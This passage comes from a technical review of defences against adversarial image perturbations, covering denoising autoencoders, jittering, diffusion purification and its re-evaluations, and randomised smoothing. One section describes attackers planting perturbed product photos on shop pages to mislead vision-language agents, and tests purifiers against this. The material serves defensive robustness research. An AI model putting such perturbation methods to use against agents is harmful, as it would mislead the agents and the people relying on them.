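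| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Black square over part of the image | 78 | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

Noise with full covariance was best for 13 of the 14 modifications tested, but its advantage was less general in other settings. In the first layer, for instance, noise with separate variances did better against weak and moderate attacks.

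No single noise covariance protected against every modification. Noise modelled on rotation, motion blur or a hidden patch gave little or no protection against most other modifications. Noise modelled on one gradient attack protected against others, but so did noise modelled on the network's response to plain Gaussian noise. Under a strong gradient attack with changes of 0.18 per pixel, the Gaussian version reached 33 per cent, while noise modelled on that attack reached 25 per cent. This is probably because the early layers shape any noise that enters them. Isotropic input noise reaches the second layer with covariance of about σ²JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers before it. Much of the useful structure may therefore come from the network rather than the attack.

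Adversarial training still did better, with 74 per cent accuracy against projected gradient descent at 0.1 per pixel, compared with 57 per cent for structured noise. The 57 per cent figure may be too high if the attack did not average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

### Denoisers trained on adversarial perturbations

Liao and colleagues trained their guided denoiser on perturbations made in advance for the classifier alone. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, instead computed new perturbations at every training step, against the autoencoder D and the classifier C together. For an image x with label y, training minimises

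max L(C(D(x + δ)), y) + λ · d(D(x), x),

where the maximum is over all δ within an l-infinity limit, L is the classifier's loss and d is the reconstruction error on the clean image. Only the autoencoder's weights change. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks on the complete system and changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Defence | Clean images | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
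| None | 89.2% | 10.4% |
| Guided denoiser | 83.3% | 9.7% |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 71.1% | 48.2% |

The autoencoder withstood an adaptive attack that defeated the guided denoiser, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 25 percentage points. Training the classifier itself gave better robustness and better clean accuracy than the autoencoder did. The autoencoder's accuracy under static attacks was 62.8 per cent, nearly the same as on clean images, so testing with static attacks alone would have missed the loss of about 20 points under the adaptive attack.

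A separate autoencoder can protect classifiers without retraining them. On MNIST, Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder for one convolutional network, then placed it in front of other classifiers. Under attacks on each new combination, accuracy was 88 to 91 per cent for three convolutional networks and 71.8 per cent for a network without convolutions, compared with 94.8 per cent for the original network. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised accuracy for the non-convolutional network to 85.4 per cent.

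Li and colleagues also tested an attack that was not used in training, which searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by l2 length, that fools the classifier. Accuracy under this attack was 82.7 per cent on MNIST and 0.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. Because the attack set no upper limit on length, it should eventually fool any classifier, and only the lengths it needed could show whether the autoencoder helped. The CIFAR-10 result therefore does not support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the training gave no protection against l2 attacks. The MNIST result is more suspicious, because an attack that fails despite having no size limit is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

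*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* presents a defence against unfamiliar attacks. Its autoencoder trains on images from two kinds of attack, while a second network learns to identify the attack behind each image from its hidden code. The encoder learns to make this identification fail, so that the code keeps what the attacked images have in common. An extra loss term pushes the codes for every attack towards the same Gaussian distribution, and the decoder restores the clean image from the code.

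The filter was trained only on two versions of projected gradient descent, but it also worked fairly well against other static attacks on MNIST. An attack that changes selected pixels succeeded 16.8 per cent of the time against the filter and 50.6 per cent against a guided denoiser trained on the same perturbations. An attack that slightly warps the image succeeded 13.7 per cent of the time against the filter and 36.4 per cent against the denoiser. Including another version of the warping attack in training lowered its success rate against the filter to 7.9 per cent.

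The defence worked much less well against adaptive attacks. Two settings of a white-box attack on the filter and an MNIST classifier together succeeded 58.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time. Another attack, which replaced the filter's gradient with that of the identity function, succeeded 24.7 per cent of the time on MNIST and 60.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. An autoencoder already has a usable gradient, so the lower MNIST rate mostly reflects a weaker attack.

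Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2020), in *Ensemble Noise Simulation to Handle Uncertainty about Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, trained a DAE on perturbations generated with three attack methods and several classifiers. Covering different classifier designs helped more than covering different attack methods. The full training mixture included the attack method used in the test, so the experiment measured protection against known attacks, not new ones. All the attacks were static. When an attack was weak enough that the classifier was still 98.2 per cent accurate, the DAE filters lowered accuracy.

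### Denoising inside the classifier

A network can also denoise its own hidden codes. The ladder network, which Valpola proposed in 2015, adds random noise at each layer of a classifier. A decoder learns to recover each layer's clean values from the noisy ones and its reconstruction of the layer above. Training minimises the classification loss and all the reconstruction errors together.

*Adversarial Training with Ladder Networks* (Maroñas Molano, Albiol Colomer and Paredes Palacios, 2017) compares random and structured noise on MNIST by changing every pixel by the same amount, up or down. The ladder network's error rose from 0.51 to 0.61 per cent when the signs of the changes were random, and to 6.87 per cent when they came from the gradient of the loss. The two perturbations have the same l2 and l-infinity size, so the elevenfold difference in error is due to direction alone. Maroñas Molano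 and colleagues concluded that the ladder network is not robust. Stronger attacks with several steps would probably raise the error further.

In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) inserted small DAEs between a classifier's layers. They argued that hidden codes lie on a flatter manifold than images do, so a code that has left the manifold should be easier to recognise. Each DAE learns to remove Gaussian noise added to the codes of clean images, and to turn the code of an adversarial image back into that of the original. The researchers also used adversarial training for the classifier.

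The gains over adversarial training alone were small. Under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy rose from 97.0 to 98.1 per cent on MNIST and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a single-step attack was 79.3 per cent with adversarial training alone, 79.8 per cent with an autoencoder on the input and 81.8 per cent with one in the hidden layers.

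Results on MNIST suggest that random noise contributed little. Under a single-step attack, the fortified network classified 96.5 per cent of images correctly without the loss on adversarial codes, about the same as adversarial training alone, and 98.0 per cent with it. But ordinary adversarial training reached 99.2 per cent once Lamb and colleagues changed the activation function, so their original baseline had been too weak.

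Lamb and colleagues also used the same attacks in training and testing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the single-step attack was about 80 per cent whether the limit was 0.03 or 0.3 per pixel, although a tenfold increase should have lowered it. The network may have learned to recognise patterns left by the attack, a problem that Roth and colleagues call label leaking. However, Lamb and colleagues found that large enough perturbations defeated their Fashion-MNIST network, which is evidence against gradient masking in that network. They acknowledge that fortified layers have improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

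The approach has clearer benefits when the disturbance isn't adversarial. In *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) trained networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and repeatedly denoised the hidden state between symbols. When the task was to decide whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, denoising improved accuracy on new sequences and on inputs with random noise, even though the training inputs had no noise.

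### More random noise than the task contains

The evidence so far seems to say that random noise buys little protection in the worst case. For denoisers judged by their own output, there is an important exception. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, studied the worst-case error

E[max ‖D(y + e) − x‖²],

where y is the noisy image, x the clean one, and the maximum is over all perturbations e of length up to ε. Jittering means adding extra Gaussian noise to y during training and otherwise training as usual. They proved that, with the right amount of extra noise, jittering gives the linear denoiser with the smallest worst-case error.

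The proof assumes Gaussian data spread evenly over a flat subspace with many dimensions. Let P be the average squared length of the clean signal and N that of the noise inside the subspace. For ε² < P, the best denoiser discards everything outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by

α = [P − ε√(PN/(P + N − ε²))] / (P + N).

In the earlier example, the 16 signal directions give P = 16 and, with σ = 0.1, N = 0.16. If the variance elsewhere is zero, ordinary training gives a gain of 0.990. Protecting against perturbations of length 2.8 lowers the gain to 0.894, which jittering produces with extra noise of σ = 0.33. The worst-case squared error falls from about 10.1 to 9.4, while the ordinary error roughly doubles, from 0.16 to 0.31. These figures are approximate because 16 dimensions are few. Even the best possible linear denoiser therefore passes on 89 per cent of a perturbation in the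 signal directions, because removing much more would lose too much of the image.

Random noise is enough here because one number, α, determines both the average and the largest gain. Every signal direction has the same variance and therefore the same gain, and the gain elsewhere is zero. Extra noise can't lower the average without lowering the maximum. This no longer holds when directions need different gains. Sharpening a blurred image, for example, means amplifying some patterns more than others, and Krainovic and colleagues calculated that jittering then performs slightly worse than the best linear method. Their formula for the best method in such cases is a conjecture supported by simulations.

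They also trained U-Nets on photographs and used projected gradient steps to look for the input perturbation that most damaged each trained network's output. For denoising, jittering was as robust as adversarial training and had a lower error on images without the perturbation. Training with jittering took 3.0 hours on a graphics processor instead of 9.7, because it required no search for perturbations. For sharpening and MRI reconstruction, jittering improved robustness less than adversarial training did. Jittering also produced smoother images at large perturbation sizes. A direct penalty on the Jacobian avoided much of this smoothing and was similarly robust, but each pass through the training data took four times as long.

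Contractive denoisers are designed to limit how much a change in the input can change the output, but jittering doesn't guarantee such a limit for a trained U-Net. A small worst-case error in the denoised image also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will label it correctly, and Krainovic and colleagues did not test a classifier on their denoisers' output.

### Assumptions, costs and tests

The table compares the five approaches. For training on noise with a chosen covariance, it gives the results of the structured penalty at a limit of 8, because those tests involved no randomness in the network.

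| Approach | Assumption about the perturbation | Cost on clean inputs | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Contractive Network | Small, in any direction | Up to 0.5 points on MNIST | Required perturbation 8 to 27% longer |
| Structured penalty | Covariance known or estimated | 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 | No gain on CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | Similar to the training attack in type and size | 25.7 points on CIFAR-10 | 43.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
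| Fortified network | Same attack as in training | Almost none on MNIST beyond adversarial training | 1 to 2 points above adversarial training |
| Jittering | Known l2 size, in any direction | Higher ordinary error, smoother images | Matches adversarial training for denoising only |

For classifiers, computing new perturbations against the current network throughout training produced the large gains on CIFAR-10, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images the most. An adversarially trained classifier did better than an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained autoencoder in front of it, so the autoencoder is mainly useful to someone who can't retrain the classifier or has many classifiers to protect. Jittering is better when the denoised image is the final product and adversarial training would be too slow.

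## Adding random noise before denoising: diffusion purification

Unlike jittering, which adds extra noise only during training, diffusion purification adds fresh Gaussian noise to every incoming image at inference, then denoises the image and passes it to an ordinary classifier. When the method was introduced in 2022, its reported results were better than those of adversarial training, but later work has revised them sharply downwards.

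### One denoiser for many noise levels

A diffusion model is the kind of network behind many image generators. At its core is a single denoiser that has learned to handle every noise level, from almost none to so much that nothing of the image is left. In the common version, each training example combines a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation 1, at a random time t between 0 and 1:

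xₜ = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε.

The number α(t) falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1. The network receives xₜ and t and is trained to predict ε by minimizing squared error. Because xₜ and ε determine x, predicting the noise amounts to estimating the clean image. This is DAE training with the noise level as an extra input. The factor √α(t) only keeps the values in a convenient range.

To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0 in many small steps, removing a little of the noise that the network predicts at each step. The stochastic version, unlike the deterministic one, also adds a smaller amount of fresh noise at every step.

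### DiffPure, step by step

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), takes a finished diffusion model and uses only the last part of this process:

1. It chooses a time t* and mixes the incoming image with noise by the formula above, as if the image were a training example.
2. It runs the stochastic denoising steps from t* back to 0.
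3. It gives the result to the classifier.

Neither network needs adversarial images in training, so one diffusion model can protect many classifiers.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α(t*) is then about 0.90, which is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.17 to pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacks in their main test could change each value by at most 8/255, or 0.031. The noise in a typical pixel is therefore several times as large as the perturbation, and Nie and colleagues expected it to mask the perturbation. They proved that the distribution of noisy adversarial images gets steadily closer to that of noisy clean images as t* grows.

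Adding noise solves one problem of ordinary denoisers. A small perturbation alone leaves an image much closer to the clean original than the noisy training examples, which lie in a thin shell around it. Pavlova and Wei found that networks help little in this low-noise range. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.17 has a length of about 9.4, give or take 0.12. Adding an adversarial perturbation of length 1.1, which is typical for these attacks, raises the total by only 0.06, so the input's distance from the clean image is still typical of a training example.

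Along the adversarial perturbation's own direction, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, while the perturbation is more than six times as long. Matching it would take a σ of about 1, which would leave little of the picture. The theorem doesn't settle whether the noise hides the perturbation, because it doesn't quantify how close the clean and adversarial distributions are at t* = 0.1. When a clean image and its adversarial copy receive the same noise, they stay almost exactly as far apart as they were before, so any removal of the perturbation has to come from the denoising.

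Adding more noise changes what the denoising removes. In the Gaussian example, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.17 lowers the ideal gain from 0.091 to 0.033 in the directions where images hardly vary, but only from 0.990 to 0.972 in the signal directions. More noise also means that more detail is lost. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* grew, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. The best t* ranged from 0.075 for l-infinity attacks to 0.15 for attacks that warp the image.

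They also derived an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*, so it is smallest at t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing. The bound limits the harm purification can do, but it doesn't show that purification helps.

### From 71 per cent to 46

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test set and 70.6 per cent on 512 of its images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.2 per cent under attack. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, DiffPure scored 40.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent for the best adversarially trained classifier.

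DiffPure's advantage was even larger against unfamiliar attacks. A classifier trained against l-infinity perturbations got 19.2 per cent right under an l2 attack and 4.8 per cent under a warping attack. DiffPure, which was not trained against either attack, got 70.9 and 55.0 per cent.

All these figures depend on how accurately the attacker computes the gradient. An adaptive attack has to differentiate through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results of a hundred steps takes more memory than a graphics processor usually has. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the steps. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

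Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a simpler one. They computed the gradient through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, then used that gradient to attack the full defence. Projected gradient descent, with gradients averaged over 20 noise draws, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8 per cent. The same kind of attack with adjoint gradients had reduced it only to 74.4 per cent, so the difference came from how the gradient was computed, not from the choice of attack. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.6 to 24.1 per cent.

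Two methods used in earlier evaluations overstated DiffPure's robustness. Replacing the purifier's gradient with that of the identity function, which works against many defences, left DiffPure with 81.5 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack left it with 63.6 per cent and was weaker than plain projected gradient descent. Lee and Kim therefore advise against relying on either method for diffusion purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) separately re-evaluated DiffPure and reported 45.8 per cent.

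*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) then computed the exact gradient. Its program saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the step when it needs the derivatives. This keeps memory use constant but roughly doubles the running time. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 for the same classifier design, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. One row is from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), which also used exact gradients.

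| Evaluation | Gradient | What counts as a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One noise draw | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | One noise draw | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | One noise draw | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average over 50 draws | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All of 20 draws | 30.9% |

The first four rows use about 500 images each, which gives a sampling error of roughly two points, and the last uses 256, which gives about three. Given these errors, the results for a single draw have not changed measurably since 2023, and tests with exact gradients confirmed Lee and Kim's shortcut. The lower figures further down the table were counted differently. DiffPure still gives the classifier meaningful protection, but at 46 per cent it no longer beats the adversarially trained classifiers it appeared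 to overtake in 2022.

Diffusion purification has held up better against l2 attacks. For perturbations of length 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.6 per cent robust accuracy and Lee and Kim 79.5, while Du and colleagues found 70.0 per cent with a single draw. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where Du and colleagues measured 24 per cent for a classifier on which DiffPure had originally scored 40.9, though they used only 100 images.

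### One draw, many draws and a vote

DiffPure can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it classifies an adversarial image correctly on 90 per cent of runs. A single test will probably record a success, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one error. A defender who purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote will almost always be right.

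Kassis and colleagues argue that testing a single draw of the finished adversarial image, as most earlier work did, is a poor measure of robustness in either situation. They also found faults in earlier programs meant to compute exact gradients. Some averaged over too few draws, and some evaluated the network at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes because of rounding. With their own program and a larger classifier, they counted the defence as beaten if any of ten purified copies led to an error at any stage of the attack. DiffPure's accuracy was then 17.2 per cent. With a majority vote over ten copies, it was 39.5 per cent, and accuracy on clean images rose from 89.1 to 91.0 per cent.

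Voting is thus an easy improvement when ten runs are practical, although a vote of this size carries no mathematical guarantee. Du and colleagues found that averaging over 50 draws raised accuracy under the l2 attack from 70.0 to 77.7 per cent but lowered it slightly under the l-infinity attack. Averaging makes the majority answer more certain, whether it is right or wrong. It also makes the measurement steadier. When they attacked the same 60 images three times, accuracy ranged from 48 to 58 per cent with one draw and from 55 to 58 per cent with 50.

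Kassis and colleagues then used low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together, to defeat the vote as well. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3 per cent even with a vote over 128 copies, and to zero for three ImageNet classifiers. The theory of gains predicts that such perturbations are hard to remove, but this isn't a matched comparison. Kassis and colleagues limited the perturbations by a perceptual score, which estimates how different two pictures look to people, rather than by length or by the largest change to a pixel, so they may have been much larger than those in the table.

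Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. According to the theorem, an adaptive attack changes the diffusion model itself, so that it produces adversarial images instead of natural ones. They derive this by writing the network's weights as if they depended on the input, although the weights stay fixed. Without that step, the argument reduces to the chain rule, which lets an attacker exploit the denoiser's errors along with the classifier's. This still refutes the belief that purified images always lie on the manifold of natural images, because only an ideal denoiser would ensure that.

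### What the attacker doesn't know

If the added noise does not hide the perturbation's direction, the 46 per cent must have another explanation. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed that DiffPure mainly keeps the attacker from finding the best direction for the perturbation. They tested this by giving the attacker the exact noise values the defence would use.

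Liu and Wei compared stochastic with deterministic denoising. If the robustness came from the initial noise washing out the perturbation, revealing that noise to the attacker should affect both versions in the same way. But the deterministic version lost almost all its robustness, while the stochastic one kept a large part. When the attacker also knew the noise of the later steps, the stochastic version's robust accuracy fell to 16.8 per cent.

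Liu and Wei ran a similar experiment with a somewhat different diffusion model. An attacker who averaged over random draws reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 59.3 per cent, and one who knew the draw reduced it to 23.7 per cent. Liu and Wei also found that purification moved adversarial images further from the clean originals, contrary to the common belief that it brings them closer. The images' average distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and their structural similarity, for which 1 means identical, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The same happened with uniform random noise in place of an attack.

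The initial noise destroys fine detail, and the stochastic steps replace it with plausible detail that differs from draw to draw. Even an ideal model would do this, because its output is one random candidate for the clean image. The mean squared distance of such a candidate from the true image is exactly twice the mean squared error of the best single estimate. Most of the substituted detail doesn't affect a classifier's decision, so distance from the clean image is a poor measure of how well a purifier protects the classifier.

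When the draw is held fixed, all the images in a small neighbourhood move in nearly the same direction and end up closer together. Liu and Wei measured this contraction as an average gain of 0.23 and used it to predict accuracy. For each test image, they found the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without the purifier, then assumed that the purifier shrinks every perturbation by its average gain. The table gives the results for an attacker who knows the draw.

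| Version | Average gain | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| The same, without the initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good given that they use only the average gain. An attacker looks for directions with higher gain, which may be why two of the three measured values are lower than predicted. The second row fits the original rationale least well, because leaving out the initial noise made the purifier *more* robust to this attacker. The protection that remains when nothing is hidden from the attacker therefore comes from the denoising steps.

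The third row helps explain why deterministic denoising cut DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 70.6 to 39.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues, who reported this early result, suggested that less randomness makes the attacker's task easier. The higher gain of deterministic denoising also contributes. For Gaussian data with variance λ in some direction, the noisy image has variance λ + σ². A deterministic process must multiply by √(λ/(λ + σ²)) to return images with the right variance. The stochastic process can multiply by the smaller factor λ/(λ + σ²) because it makes up the missing variance with fresh noise. With λ = 0.001 and σ = 0.17, the two gains are 0.18 and 0.033. Fresh noise therefore lets the denoiser discard more of the input, apart from any confusion it causes the attacker.

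Liu and Wei regard the difference between 59.3 and 23.7 per cent as gradient masking. Perturbations computed for two different draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. Perturbations averaged over many draws had a similarity of 0.17 with the best perturbation for a given draw. Liu and Wei conclude that an attacker who averages over draws is still far from the best perturbation.

But an attacker who cannot know the draw needs one perturbation that works on most draws, and there may not be a very good one. If the best perturbations for different draws have an average similarity of 0.08 to one another, no single direction can have an average similarity to them above √0.08, or 0.29. If the boundaries are also flat and each draw has one harmful direction, a perturbation for all draws would have to be about three and a half times as long as one for a known draw. Better attacks could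 still lower the accuracy, because 0.17 is below the limit of 0.29. The gap between 0.29 and 1 is protection that lasts as long as the draw stays secret and the attacker cannot keep trying.

Liu and colleagues note that someone who knows the seed of the program's random number generator can work out the noise that will be added. To handle that case and strengthen the denoising itself, they train the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. They repeatedly compute perturbations that still mislead a fixed classifier after denoising, then train the diffusion model to remove them. Because diffusion models are designed for Gaussian noise, Liu and colleagues replace each perturbation's values with Gaussian ones in the same rank order before training on it. The perturbation then has the histogram of random noise but is still structured, because its large and small values stay in the same places.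 They report better robustness across several diffusion methods, attacks and datasets.

### More noise, closer control

In contrast, the defence *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, January 2026) relies on more randomness. It adds much stronger noise than DiffPure at the start and extra noise during the denoising steps. This alone would turn many images into pictures of something else, so *NADD* steers the result towards a ring around the incoming image. The ring's outer limit preserves the content, while its inner limit prevents a perfect copy, which would restore the perturbation if the incoming image were adversarial.

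They report 44.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, about two percentage points above the previous record. Their purifier needs 29 denoising steps and takes 1.1 seconds per image, while Lee and Kim's strongest defence, which purifies each image eight times, takes 47 seconds. Using so few steps also makes the evaluation more credible, because an attacker can compute the full gradient directly.

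The headline figure of 44.2 per cent still comes from AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found to overstate DiffPure's accuracy by 17 points on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues say their defence does not depend on obscuring the gradient, and they also describe attacks that average over random draws. But they conjecture that the extra noise helps by deceiving attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which sounds much like the mechanism Liu and colleagues identified. The 44.2 per cent should not be compared with the 24 per cent that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure until someone attacks the defence with exact gradients, many draws and several purified copies per image.

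### Purifiers for models that read pages

A vision-language model can act as an agent that reads a screenshot and decides what to click. Outsiders supply much of what appears on a web page, so an attacker may be able to plant a perturbed picture there. Screenshots are larger than the photographs in the tests above, and the agent's decision may depend on a few letters or one small picture.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion purifiers under these conditions, mainly with an agent built on the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Existing purifiers resize each image to the size on which the diffusion model was trained, usually 256 by 256 pixels. DiffPure-VLM, a version of DiffPure for vision-language models, does this too. On questions about text in undamaged photographs, resizing and purifying lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. When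 Lin and colleagues cut the image into overlapping tiles and purified each at full size, the same method lowered accuracy by 4.0 points.

The small loss also depended on voting. The tiled purifier lost 10.8 points when it averaged the scores of four purified copies. Limiting the loss to 4.0 points required a vote over 20 copies, each of which took 1.4 seconds.

The attacks used shop pages with five products, from which the agent had to choose one. The attacker could change pixel values in the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64 on the 0–255 scale, which was visible but left the product recognisable to people. The perturbations were computed without accounting for any purifier, but some were made robust to JPEG compression, rescaling, blur and mild noise, as they would have to be on the web. Against these robust perturbations, the agent's accuracy was 85.0 per cent with the tiled purifier.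 It was at most 40.0 per cent with simple treatments that reduced accuracy on clean pages by a similar amount (JPEG compression, fewer colour levels or added Gaussian noise without denoising).

Adding random noise alone thus did little, as expected for structured perturbations, and the improvement came from denoising. Varying the noise level by region or by input did not help. The purifier normally uses a noise level of t = 0.4 in the regions the model responds to most and 0.2 elsewhere, but removing this distinction made no clear difference. Another purifier, which estimates the right noise level for each input, used about 0.05 on the attacked pages. This was much too low, and accuracy was 56.7 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for a fixed level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. The estimate had hardly changed under attack because the estimator did not distinguish low-frequency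 perturbations from ordinary picture content.

Purification also reduced clean accuracy by altering the same pixels it protected. In the text task, an attack confined to the letters succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for one confined to an equal area without text. Purifying only the text reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole image, so a defender cannot avoid the loss by leaving the unimportant parts of the page alone.

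In a harder test than the static attacks, Lin and colleagues attacked 60 pages through the defence itself, again with changes of up to 64. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the static column shows the worst result over all the perturbations they had prepared.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier, noise levels 0.4 and 0.2 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Purifier, noise levels 0.4 and 0.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
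| Purifier, noise level 0.2 everywhere | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise only, σ = 16/255 | 39.6 | 12.1 |

The purifiers kept between 60 and 91 per cent of their static accuracy, while the simple treatments kept less than a third. A higher noise level in most of the image seems to have helped a great deal, while lowering clean accuracy by about two more points. But the adaptive attack averaged its gradient over only two noise draws at each step, whereas Lee and Kim used 20, as did Du and colleagues, so Lin and colleagues call these results upper bounds. The 80.8 per cent result came from the version with the most noise, for which two draws give the attacker the least information.

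## Guarantees from random noise: smoothing with a denoiser

A defence's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it, as happened with DiffPure. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound, which holds against every perturbation up to a certain l2 length. It makes many copies of an image, adds a different draw of Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

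### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the bound in the form now in use. Let f be any classifier, known as the base classifier, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose f gives the winning label to noisy copies of an image x with probability at least p, where p is above ½. Then the vote has the same winner for every image whose l2 distance from x is less than

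R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ, but the cloud keeps its shape. To prove the bound, one looks for the base classifier that loses the most votes from this shift, given that it had a share p before. The worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, with every point beyond it misclassified. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by the length of δ, so the winning label's share falls to

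Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Every other base classifier keeps at least this share. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share from 99 to 63 per cent, which is still a majority.

Only the length of δ matters, because isotropic noise spreads equally in all directions. The bound therefore covers stripes, blotches and perturbations computed with full knowledge of the network. It holds whatever the shape of the real decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

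Ford and colleagues used the same half-space formula to estimate the distance from x to the base classifier's nearest error. That classifier may well have errors much closer to x than the distance R, but too few noisy copies land on them to change the majority vote.

The noise in DiffPure is too small for the formula to give a useful guarantee. On CIFAR-10 its σ is 0.17, while a typical perturbation has length 1.1. To certify that length, the classifier would have to mislabel fewer than one in about 20 billion noisy copies.

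Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. Their program estimates the winning label from 100 noisy copies, then counts how often that label appears among 100,000 new ones. It uses the count to calculate a lower limit for p with 99.9 per cent confidence, and abstains if the limit is not above ½. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the maximum is 3.2σ.

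Researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy photographs and reached 49 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

### What the denoiser has to do

A large radius requires a base classifier that is accurate on noisy copies of its input, and an ordinary classifier is not. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that smoothing a standard ImageNet classifier gave a certified accuracy of only 4 per cent at a radius of 0.5. Placing a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier raised this to 33 per cent.

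The denoiser in this system has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defence adds, which is the task it was trained for. It doesn't have to remove the attacker's perturbation. In the Gaussian example, a perturbation in the signal directions keeps 99 per cent of its length after passing through the denoiser. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier f. The guarantee depends on how often f is right on noisy copies of the clean image.

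Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to minimize squared error and others to preserve the label the classifier gives the clean image. The second loss gave better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It resembles the loss used to train Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, which an adaptive attack defeated completely. In Salman and colleagues' method, the protection comes from the noise and the vote, so a weakness in the denoiser lowers the certified radius but can't invalidate it.

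The method also works without access to the classifier's weights. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers using substitute classifiers and still achieved 31 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services.

They mention that Lecuyer and colleagues, who introduced smoothing as a provable defence, had earlier used DAEs for the same purpose. Lecuyer's group placed the DAEs in front of large classifiers, mainly to speed up training, and then adjusted the classifiers as well.

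### A diffusion model used as a DAE

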